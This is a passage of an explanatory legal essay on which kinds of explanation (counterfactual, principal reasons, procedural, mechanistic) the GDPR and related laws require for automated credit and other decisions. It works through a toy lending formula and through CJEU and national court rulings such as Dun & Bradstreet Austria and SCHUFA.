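# What Kind of Explanation the Laws on Automated Decisions Require from AI Systems

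## Four kinds of explanation and what a right over automated decisions contains

Laws on automated decisions give people rights when a computer system decides something important about them, such as whether they get a loan, a job interview or an insurance payout. Many of these are data protection laws, which govern what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Legislators elsewhere have often borrowed its wording. Others are consumer credit laws, such as those in the United States that have required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning became common.

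In data protection law, the *data subject* is the person whose personal data an organisation processes and about whom it makes decisions. The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process those data, and it must provide the explanation. *Profiling* is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their creditworthiness.

Many of these laws entitle the person to an explanation or something close to one. It is much less clear what the explanation must contain, because one refusal can have several true explanations that point to different facts.

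### The parts of a decision right

A right over automated decisions is a set of rules, and the same few rules appear in many laws. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, discusses the GDPR alongside the EU's AI Act, and the two are clearly similar. The GDPR contains nearly all of these rules, so it is a good example.

A right over automated decisions starts with a trigger, the test a decision must meet before the right applies. Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision is solely automated if the controller makes it without meaningful human involvement. The effect must also be serious, so a refused loan would count but a film recommendation would not. Other laws have different triggers. Article 86 of the AI Act applies to decisions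 made on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. American credit law has no automation trigger, so a bank that turns down an applicant must give reasons whether a scoring system or a loan officer made the decision.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, and when the person has explicitly consented. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, point out that the article can be read as a ban or as only a right to object, which would let the controller keep making such decisions until somebody objects.

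The GDPR uses the same wording for notice and explanation but requires them at different times. Under Articles 13 and 14, the controller must tell people, around the time it collects their data, that it makes automated decisions, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and likely consequences for them. Under Article 15, the right of access, a person can ask for the same information later. Recital 71 goes further and mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. Courts use recitals, which form the preamble of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but recitals are not binding by themselves, and the drafters left this right out of Article 22.

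Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) still requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a view, and a way to contest the decision.

It is hard to contest a decision without an explanation, and State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, treat explanation as a prerequisite for contesting. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, consider information meaningful if it lets the person do something, such as work out whether she has a discrimination claim. How much information she needs depends on what she wants to do. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision, and they ask only for the former.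 They also distinguish contesting a past decision from *recourse*, which means changing something to get a better decision in the future.

### Four kinds of explanation

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for the GDPR. In their loan example, the bank refused you because your income was £30,000, and would have offered you the loan at £45,000 if everything else about you had stayed the same. Because the explanation relates the decision to facts outside the model, a lender can give it without describing how the model works internally. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sorts counterfactuals into five types, and nearly all existing methods generate the same one.

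*Principal reasons* are a short list of the factors that weighed most against (or for) the person in a particular decision. This form of explanation comes from American credit law. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, in the official commentary of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must be factors that the creditor actually considered or scored, and more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

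A *procedural explanation* describes which data, criteria and steps the controller applied and where a human was involved. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that wrote the early guidance on the GDPR, recommended a similar kind of explanation. Its list, which State and colleagues reproduce, includes the categories of data, the reasons for considering them, how the controller builds a profile, why the profile is relevant and how the controller uses it in a decision.

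A *mechanistic explanation* describes the computation by which the model turned the input into the output. In a 2017 draft that Selbst and Powles quote, the Working Party rated a complex mathematical explanation as generally less relevant to applicants than the categories of data, but it wanted controllers to supply the mathematics where experts need it to verify the process.

Counterfactuals and principal reasons are easy to confuse because both pick out a few features and leave the rest of the model undisclosed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) distinguishes them by their point of comparison. A counterfactual measures the applicant's distance from the decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal, while principal reasons, on the methods that the American commentary suggests, measure the distance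 from average applicants. Their purposes also differ, since a counterfactual offers guidance for next time and principal reasons work more like a justification of the lender's decision.

### One refusal, explained four ways

Suppose a lender approves anyone who reaches 560 points on this formula:

score = 480 + 2 × (months in job) + 0.5 × (monthly income in tens of euros) − 60 × (missed payments)

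An applicant has been in her job for 20 months, earns 1,200 euros a month and has missed one payment. Her score is 480 + 40 + 60 − 60 = 520, so the lender refuses her. The mechanistic explanation is this arithmetic together with the pass mark, because the model did nothing else.

She is 40 points short, and any one of three changes would have closed the gap. She would have scored 580 with no missed payment, and 560 with either 40 months in the job or an income of 2,000 euros. Combined changes would also have been enough, such as 30 months in the job and an income of 1,600 euros, which together give 560.

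Identifying the principal reasons for our applicant's score requires comparing her with a reference applicant. Say the lender's reference applicant has 60 months in the job, 1,600 euros a month and no missed payments, which gives a score of 680. Our applicant scores 160 points lower, and because the formula only adds up points for each factor, the difference can be divided exactly among the factors.

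| Factor | Applicant | Reference applicant | Points behind reference | Single change that wins approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 20 months | 60 months | 80 | 40 months |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Monthly income | €1,200 | €1,600 | 20 | €2,000 |

A refusal notice on this basis would list length of employment, then payment history, then income.

The procedural account might read as follows. The lender took the applicant's employment and income from her application form and her payment history from a credit bureau, because these had predicted repayment among earlier borrowers. A program weighted and added them, then compared the total with a fixed pass mark. No employee looked at the file before the lender refused her, but she can ask for one to review it. Nearly all of this account would apply equally to any other refused applicant.

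### Why the answers differ

Without the missed payment, the applicant would be approved with 20 points to spare, but the largest shortfall is time in the job. A lender that gives only one reason can truthfully give either, and the applicant's understanding of what went wrong will depend on which one it gives.

The order of the reasons also depends on the group the applicant is compared with. The CFPB commentary accepts a comparison with the average of either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose people in the second group average 30 months in the job, an income of 1,000 euros and half a missed payment, which gives a score of exactly 560. Compared with them, our applicant is 30 points behind on missed payments, 20 behind on time in the job and 10 ahead on income. Missed payments are now the first reason on the list and income is no longer on it, although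 nothing about her or the formula has changed.

Income is the odd case even with the original reference. It accounts for 20 of the 160 points, yet raising hers to the reference level of 1,600 euros only gets her to 540. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that is causal, meaning that replacing their values with chosen alternatives changes the decision, and irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do the same. If the reference applicant supplies the alternative values, the missed payment is one such explanation and time in the job is another. Income appears in none. (It comes back as soon as one allows 2,000 euros as the alternative, so a good deal hangs on that choice.)

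They take the point further with a toy model in which the input that contributes most to the score makes no difference to the decision. The model has three inputs and gives a score of 22 against a threshold of 1. A standard feature attribution method, which divides a model's output among its inputs, gives the third input the largest share, 10 of the 22. Without that input, the score is still 2, so the decision does not change.

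Counterfactuals can also mislead an applicant who acts on them. Barocas and colleagues observe that people often raise their income by changing jobs, which reduces their time in the job. In the lending formula, a new job at 2,000 euros would add 40 points for income but remove the 40 she had for her 20 months in her current job, so her score would stay at 520. The lender would approve her if she stayed ten more months and got a rise to 1,600 euros, but none of the three counterfactuals includes that combination, because each changes only one thing.

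If she wants to contest the refusal rather than plan around it, she needs different facts again. Perhaps the bureau recorded the missed payment by mistake. Correcting the entry would win her the loan, but she would be unlikely to check it if the letter mentioned only her length of employment. Huang and Grote make a similar argument about discrimination. In their example, an employer would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, which is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The employer would also have hired him if he had been white. They hold that Kenji may rely on the fact about race even though it is not the minimal change, and even if race was not the primary reason for the rejection. This seems right, and it is a problem for any law that lets the decision maker choose the explanation, because the decision maker has little motive to volunteer a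 counterfactual that could be used against it.

### The system or the decision, before or after

Legal argument over the GDPR has centred on two other distinctions that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi set out. The first is between explaining the system in general, including its kinds of data, criteria and overall logic, and explaining a specific decision, such as an applicant's score and how her own data produced it. The second is between explanations given before the decision (*ex ante*) and after it (*ex post*). Before the decision, only the system can be explained, because the specific decision has not yet been made. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi inferred that the notice duties in Articles 13 and 14, which fall due in advance, cannot contain a right to the reasons for a particular refusal. They read Article 15 as limited to the system too.

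Selbst and Powles replied that the line between system and decision is much thinner than this. Models of this kind are generally deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, and a complete explanation of the system together with a person's data also explains the decision about her. They are clearly right about the lending formula. Anyone who has it before applying can put in her own figures and work out the result, the counterfactuals and, given a reference applicant, the shortfalls. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concede that fully disclosing a simple or linear model makes the reasons for a decision predictable in advance.

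The distinction matters when disclosure is partial. Suppose the lender publishes only that it considers time in the job, income and missed payments. That describes the system accurately, but our applicant could not tell from it whether she would pass or why she failed. Selbst and Powles think a bare list of features might help a person catch errors but is not much of an explanation. In its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what Article 15 requires.

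Counterfactuals and principal reasons concern one person's figures, so a controller normally gives them after the decision. It can give a procedural account or a formula either before or after the decision.

### Why a formula works here and fails for a large network

The lending formula works as a mechanistic explanation because it is short and its terms stand for things the applicant recognises. Each month in her job adds two points, whatever her income or payment record, so she can see what each fact contributed and use simple algebra to work out what would have changed the result. The formula is also the actual computation, not a simplified version of it.

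A large neural network is also a formula, and a lender could in principle print it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe such a model as containing millions of variables whose behaviours depend on one another. A very patient applicant could repeat the arithmetic for her own application and arrive at the same score. She would still not know how her 20 months in the job had affected it, because their effect runs through many of those variables at once and depends on the rest of her file. More time in a job may not always move the score in the same direction. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more.

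A counterfactual may also stop being true over time. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a borrower who plans to save for two years to reach the account balance that would have got her the loan. With a complex model, that balance may no longer be enough by then, because she is two years older. In the lending formula, extra income that adds 40 points now will still add 40 points in two years.

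A mechanistic explanation of a large network therefore has to work at a level between the raw numbers and the decision, describing parts of the network whose function people can name and whose effect on the output they can test. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for such parts, which they call features and circuits.

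## The Dun and Bradstreet ruling on the EU right of access

Lawyers argued for most of a decade about which of these explanations, if any, the GDPR entitles people to. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered much of the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a proposed phone contract for ten euros a month.

### The wording and the dispute over it

Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR use the same words to require "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller must also tell the person how significant the processing is and what its "envisaged consequences" are for her. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person directly, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data from another source. All three provisions apply "at least" to the solely automated decisions in Article 22.

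None of them contains the word "explanation", and neither does Article 22(3), which gives people the right "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". Only recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the dispute in 2016 with a paper arguing that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least relate the inputs to the predictions, so that a person could find out which features mattered most. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi read Articles 13 to 15 as covering only the system, and replied that the GDPR creates only a "right to be informed". They argued partly from the word "envisaged", which suggests future consequences, even though a person using Article 15 may be asking about a past decision. Selbst and Powles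 stressed the word "meaningful" and held that the three articles do create a right to explanation, whatever it is called.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's reading would let a lender give a refused applicant the same general description of its scoring that it gave everyone else, while Selbst and Powles's reading would require the lender to give her information she could use to challenge the refusal.

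### A refused phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerns a woman the court calls CK. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract with her because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit bureau, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

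D&B gave CK a score that indicated very good credit standing, and stated that it had reached the score by giving certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the operator, relying on D&B's assessment, had decided that she was not creditworthy enough for a contract at ten euros a month.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that D&B had broken Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to give proper reasons for not providing the information. The judgment became final, but D&B supplied no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to do so because it considered that D&B had already done enough. CK challenged this before the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to state exactly what D&B must disclose. The court appointed an expert, who drew up a list. The right-hand column of the table applies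 the list to the lender in the earlier example, which adds up points for three factors and refused an applicant with a score of 520.

| What the expert required | What the lender's applicant would receive |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | 20 months in the job, €1,200 a month, one missed payment |
| The mathematical formula | 480 + 2 × months + 0.5 × tens of euros − 60 × missed payments |
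| The value she received for each factor | +40, +60 and −60 |
| The intervals within which different data get the same value | None here, but a lender might give 40 points to anyone with 18 to 23 months |
| Scores under the same rule from six months before hers to six months after | A list of other applicants' scores |

NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the case, classifies the formula as a "global explanation", an account of how the model turns any set of inputs into a score. The data and the intervals concern an earlier stage, when the bureau converts raw facts into inputs. The expert wanted CK to have the list of other people's scores so that she could verify the rest.

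The Vienna court agreed that verification was essential. It saw clear signs that D&B's information did not match the facts, and it feared that the right of access would be useless if controllers could give false answers that nobody could check. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU what the information had to contain, whether the person must be able to check it, and what should happen if it included trade secrets (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

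### From contesting a decision to explaining it

The CJEU began by interpreting the words "meaningful" and "logic", comparing different language versions of the GDPR. For "meaningful", the Dutch text uses a word that means "useful", the Romanian text uses one that means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish texts stress importance. The court treated these senses as complementary. For "logic", it drew on the Czech and Polish texts, whose terms translate as "procedure" and "principles", and these two terms became central to the ruling.

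The general purpose of Article 15 is to let people check that data about them are correct and that the controller processes the data lawfully. For solely automated decisions, the judges said the main purpose is to let the person use her rights under Article 22(3) to express her view and contest the decision (paragraph 55). Those rights would not fully protect her if she could not understand the reasons for the decision before contesting it (paragraph 56). The judges cited recital 71 and held that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced (paragraph 57).

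The ruling settles the old dispute largely in favour of Selbst and Powles. The court found the right to an explanation in Article 15 itself and used the recital only to interpret that article. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's view that Article 15 covers only the system contradicts the ruling, which expressly includes the result. The effect on advance notice under Articles 13 and 14 is less clear, because the court treats the three provisions as a whole, although no result exists yet when notice is due.

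Under paragraph 58, the person can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in reaching a specific result, and the explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Under paragraph 59, a controller cannot send only a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. In paragraph 60, the Court adopts the Working Party's advice that controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria, and need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. Under paragraph 61, the person must also be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

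The court held that a formula alone is not enough, but the judgment allows a controller to send one with a plain account of what it means. The court's word "complex" presumably matters too. The lending formula has only three factors, and a lender that sent it with the pass mark and a few sentences of explanation would probably comply.

The court did not rule on the individual items in the expert's list. It said in paragraph 63 that CK's right to the personal data themselves comes from the opening sentence of Article 15(1), which gives people access to their data whether or not anyone has made an automated decision. In paragraph 62, it suggested that for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The court's formal answer, in paragraph 66, repeats the standard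 from paragraph 58.

### Procedural, counterfactual or mechanistic

A purely procedural explanation is not enough, even though the duties to explain "procedure and principles" and to identify the data used both sound procedural. A lender could write such an explanation once and send it to everyone, and CK cannot contest her refusal with a text that applies equally to people whom D&B rated highly. Within two weeks of the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority warned credit bureaus in a circular that a general description of procedures and principles would probably not suffice and that the information had to concern the individual case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

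The case for a counterfactual standard rests on paragraph 62 of the ruling. CDBF's *Automated individual decision*, a Swiss legal commentary, links that paragraph to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed for the GDPR, and considers them a good method. The paragraph clearly resembles their proposal, but the court did not make counterfactuals compulsory. The CJEU said that the Vienna court "could, inter alia" accept them, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that such information could be appropriate. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog commentary, goes too far in presenting the effect of a variation in the data as something the controller must always explain.

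It is also doubtful that a single counterfactual would be enough. "Without the missed payment, we would have lent to you" is intelligible, but the applicant could not tell from it that the lender had also scored her income and her time in the job, which paragraph 61 entitles her to know. A fuller answer, stating how a change to each item of data would have affected the result, fits the suggestion in paragraph 62 better.

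A partly mechanistic standard also has some support. Paragraph 57 covers "the functioning of the mechanism", and the expert's list came close to a full mechanistic explanation. The CJEU did not go that far, but the Austrian authority has since moved slightly closer to the expert's position. On 25 September 2025, in a case against the credit bureau KSV1870, Datenschutzbehörde (2025) ordered the company to disclose the mathematical and statistical principles on which it calculates its score and the influence of each input. A bureau could presumably meet the requirement to disclose principles by explaining, for example, that its score is a weighted sum, without publishing every weight.

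On the most convincing reading of the ruling, the controller must give the person a procedural explanation specific to her own result, and counterfactuals are one acceptable way to make it specific. She has no general right to the computation itself, but the controller must understand it well enough to describe it truthfully, which may be the harder task with a large neural network.

### The procedure actually applied

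CK's case depends on the word "actually". D&B's statement about equal weighting was short, easy to read and about her own data, so it would have passed a test of clarity. But it apparently described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

The CJEU held that if D&B had never sent CK the profile it actually produced for the phone operator, she could obtain that profile under her right of access (paragraph 64). Explaining the logic involved includes explaining why the actual result differed from the "equal weighting" result, so D&B must explain the procedure and principles it used to reach the actual result (paragraph 65). The legal duty therefore includes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision.

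Under the lender's formula, one missed payment cancels out thirty months in the job. Suppose the lender told its applicant that it had weighted her income, time in the job and payment record equally. She would understand this and might even think it fair. But if she believed it, she would have no particular reason to check her payment record, which is the entry most worth disputing.

A controller may still simplify the explanation. "Missed payments count heavily against you" leaves out the figure of 60 but accurately describes the calculation. The court did not say how much simplification is too much. This matters for post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the decision, because some of these methods only approximate the model. If an approximation matched the model for most applicants but not for this one, it would be hard to defend as a description of the procedure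 actually applied to her.

CK also needs some way to find out whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court asked whether the information must be full enough for her to determine whether D&B really based its decision on it. In paragraph 63, the CJEU addressed only the narrower question of whether she can check that her personal data are accurate. It did not endorse the expert's list of comparison scores. D&B must therefore tell the truth about its calculation, but CK will not necessarily be able to test whether it has done so. An authority or a court is better placed to do that, which makes the second half of the ruling more important than it first appears.

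### Trade secrets and two depths of explanation

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

If the controller believes that the information it owes contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the competent authority or court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. Drawing on earlier case law, the CJEU accepted that disclosure can be full or partial. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, the person should not be refused all information.

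The authority and the applicant can therefore receive explanations of different depth. The lender in the example might give the authority its formula, with every weight and the pass mark, and give the applicant a page about her own figures. An official could then use the formula and the applicant's data to recalculate the score and check whether the page is true.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* points out that consumers still cannot get secret weightings directly, and regards disclosure to the authority as a first step. That seems a fair description. The controller's duty to hand over secrets is also limited to information that it would otherwise owe the person, which generally does not include the full algorithm. An authority that wants to examine a whole model will have to use its separate power under Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR to obtain any information it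 needs for its tasks. Its staff are bound by professional secrecy.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court soon applied the rule. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes its judgment of 28 May 2025, on a complaint from 2018. A credit bureau had claimed trade secrecy without identifying the secrets or submitting them to the court, despite the court's repeated requests. The judges rejected the claim and gave the bureau four weeks to provide an explanation. The bureau had earlier said that it held no specific scores for the complainant, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent such scores to other companies in 2016 and 2018. The scores indicated very good creditworthiness.

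### What national courts and authorities have ordered

CK's case went back to the Vienna court, which does not seem to have published a final ruling yet. Meanwhile, other courts and authorities have had to decide what counts as a sufficient explanation.

The most specific answer came from a regional court in Bavaria, two months after the CJEU's judgment. Several banks had refused a woman consumer loans of around 2,500 to 3,000 euros, often without giving reasons. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) ordered the credit bureau to tell her, for each score it had sent to a bank, which of her data it had used and what the score would have been without each item. Citing paragraph 62 of the CJEU's judgment, the court reasoned that this information would help her avoid behaviour that lowers her score, while a formula would mean nothing to her but could be valuable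 to third parties interested in the bureau's secrets. It also awarded her 3,000 euros in damages, partly because not knowing which of her data counted against her had left her feeling powerless.

Applied to the lending formula, with its pass mark of 560, the order would produce this:

| Item left out | Score without it | Change from 520 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months in the job | 480 | −40 | Refused |
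| Income of €1,200 | 460 | −60 | Refused |
| One missed payment | 580 | +60 | Approved |

The applicant would learn that she was refused the loan because of the missed payment. The order concerns removing data, not changing them in other ways, so she would not learn that another 20 months in the job would also have got her the loan.

It also does not define what it means to leave an item out. In the table, the lender counts the missing item as zero, so her 20 months in the job appear to have added 40 points to her score. If the lender instead filled the gap with the 60 months of its reference applicant, the score would be 600, and her 20 months would appear to have lowered her score by 80 points and lost her the loan.

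The Bayreuth judges foresaw that removing items one at a time can hide their effect. Suppose a score drops by 60 points whether an applicant has one missed payment or several. An applicant with two would see no change when either one was removed, and she might conclude that neither mattered. The order therefore requires the bureau to group similar items if removing any one of them would leave the score unchanged, and to state the score without the whole group. It does not cover dissimilar items that hide each other's effect in the same way, as a missed payment and an insolvency might.

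The court thought that such answers would not reveal enough for outsiders to rebuild the bureau's system. This is probably true of a complex model but not of the lending formula. If the applicant knows that the lender simply adds up points, she can work out from the table and her own data that each month in the job adds two points, each ten euros of income adds half a point and each missed payment takes away 60. She can then find the starting figure of 480 by subtraction.

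The Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) ruled against KSV1870 for explaining too little. A man applied through an agent for an energy contract in October 2023. Within a minute he received a welcome email and then a refusal on credit grounds. The supplier had automatically looked up his KSV1870 score, and it apparently rejected anyone with a score of 400 or more, on a scale where higher is worse. When he asked how the score worked, KSV1870 listed the variables that could go into it and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this trivial, since no other effect is conceivable. It found it equally unhelpful to say that payment arrears lower creditworthiness and property raises it, which is obvious.

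The authority asked whether the man could judge if the data were correct and put forward effective counter-arguments, and found that he could not. It ordered KSV1870 to tell him, in terms an average person can understand, which specific data it had used, how much each mattered and what the score could mean for a contract. The energy supplier had to provide a comparable explanation, although the authority considered its automated refusal lawful in itself. Both companies could appeal to the Federal Administrative Court, so the order may not be final.

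In Germany, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled similarly on 19 November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA, a credit bureau, had failed to explain the specific factors and weighting behind a consumer's score of 85.96 percent. A lender had rejected the consumer's loan application. The court required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA give the consumer an individual explanation.

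Not every German court has followed. The Bamberg Higher Regional Court, which also hears appeals from Bayreuth, announced in January 2026 that it intended to dismiss an appeal in another scoring case. The judges held in OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) that Article 15(1)(h) does not entitle anyone to all the processing steps and the underlying algorithms. The CJEU agrees on that point, but the judges relied on an adviser's opinion from the earlier SCHUFA case and did not mention C-203/22 or discuss the more limited explanation that the CJEU requires. The facts were also much weaker than in Bayreuth, because the claimant only vaguely suspected that a poor score had prevented a tenancy.

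Austria's Supreme Administrative Court narrowed access in two rulings on 11 June 2026. In one, a man sought the statistics that a credit bureau had used to calculate his score, arguing that they were his personal data because the bureau had linked them to his age and place of residence. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules*, the court accepted that a score is personal data but held that the general statistics behind it are not. It left open whether a bureau must disclose them as part of the logic involved. A person who wants to know about a model's general parameters will therefore have to rely on the right to an explanation rather than the right to see her own data.

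The other ruling limits who can claim that explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019. The lower court found that a poor score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and decided that this possibility entitled him to an explanation. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) set that judgment aside because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific decision about him, or what effect it had on him.

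## Which decisions count in Europe

CK had a right to an explanation only because the refusal she received counted as a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The words "at least" in Article 15(1)(h) allow for explanations in other cases but do not clearly require them. If a loan officer genuinely weighs each application, a refused applicant can still ask the lender for her data, but the GDPR may not entitle her to know why she was refused.

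### The threshold and its exceptions

Article 22(1) applies only to decisions about a person that are solely automated and have serious effects. Recital 71 gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

Because of the word "solely", controllers could try to avoid the rule by adding a person to the process. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidance, a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Suppose the lender in the earlier example sends an applicant's score to an employee, who sees only the number 520 and clicks "refuse". That decision is still solely automated. If the employee reads the whole file and sometimes approves people below the pass mark, the decision is probably not solely automated, even though the score influenced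 her.

The three exceptions in Article 22(2), for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, determine whether a controller may make such a decision, but they do not remove the duty to explain it. A lender that has the applicant's consent to automated scoring must still explain a refusal, and so must a lender that broke the law by deciding without a valid exception. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must provide its own safeguards. Article 22(4) adds stricter limits for sensitive data, such as health data.

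The contract exception is the most disputed, because a person could make nearly any decision a machine makes. The Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, so a controller cannot rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work equally well. It accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to produce a shortlist. The lender would find it harder to argue that automation is necessary, since an employee could check three figures in a minute or two.

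### When a credit score is a decision

Credit bureaus argued that Article 22 did not cover them for a different reason, namely that they made no decisions. SCHUFA, the largest credit bureau in Germany, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations and sells these scores to banks and other businesses. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a bank refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA for an explanation. It disclosed her score and outlined in general terms how it calculates scores, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it had considered or how it had weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

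The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ challenged this before the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be a decision. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the CJEU held that it can. A bureau that calculates a score automatically makes an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of a calculation. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

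The CJEU wanted to prevent companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the work between them. In the earlier example, suppose a bureau calculates the applicant's 520 points and sends the lender only the total. The lender refuses her because she is below 560, but it cannot tell her where the 520 came from. The bureau can, but if it has made no decision, Article 15(1)(h) does not oblige it to tell her. She would then have a right to an explanation only from the lender, which cannot give one. If an employee of the lender also reviewed the file, she might have no right against either company.

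The judgment also settled whether Article 22(1) is a ban or only a right to object, a question raised by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. The CJEU read it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A bureau whose scores count as decisions therefore needs one of the three exceptions. A German provision on scoring might have met the exception for decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law and left the Wiesbaden court to decide. This threatened SCHUFA more than having to explain its scores, because its scoring would be unlawful without a valid exception.

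The CJEU did not define "draws strongly". SCHUFA responded to the judgment by saying that most of its customers considered the score important but not generally decisive on its own. That does not really answer the point, since a bank can draw strongly on a score and still consider other information. But it does show the weakness of the test, which is that the bureau's duty depends on how its customers use the score. The same score may be a decision when a bank relies heavily on it but not when a landlord only glances at it, and the applicant usually cannot see how either of them used it. The man in the Austrian mail-order case had a similar difficulty.

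The CJEU's reasoning is not specific to credit. A company that sells fraud scores to insurers or test scores to employers seems to be in the same position if its customers reject nearly everyone who scores badly.

### A simpler score

In 2024, the German government proposed a bill to give scoring a new legal basis. It would have required companies to list, on request, the criteria that most influenced a person's score, which is close to the American duty to state principal reasons. The bill lapsed when the legislative term ended early.

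In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score that uses only twelve criteria, including payment defaults, the age of the person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their current address. The number of points for each criterion is public, so consumers can work out their own score, which ranges from 100 to 999. SCHUFA postponed the launch from the end of 2025 to March 2026.

This is a mechanistic explanation, and consumers can follow it for the same reason they can follow the lending formula. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, counts logistic regression among the models that someone with a little expertise can understand directly. SCHUFA has said that its older scores also came mostly from logistic regression. If so, secrecy and the number of inputs kept OQ from understanding her score, and SCHUFA could remove both obstacles without any new explanation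 technique. A lender that relies on a large neural network could not make its decisions understandable just by publishing the model, although it could switch to a simpler one.

The new score helps a refused applicant only if her bank uses it. Banks set their approval rules around a particular score and have to retest those rules before changing it, so they do not all switch as soon as SCHUFA launches a new one. It is unclear how many have switched. If a bank refused an applicant using an older score, the published points table would be clear but would not describe the procedure actually applied to her, which would leave her in much the same position as CK.

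### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on automated decisions about work in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of them in Britain, had asked how the companies used software to manage them. They sued in the Netherlands, where the companies responsible for the data were based. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had rejected most of their claims about automated decisions.

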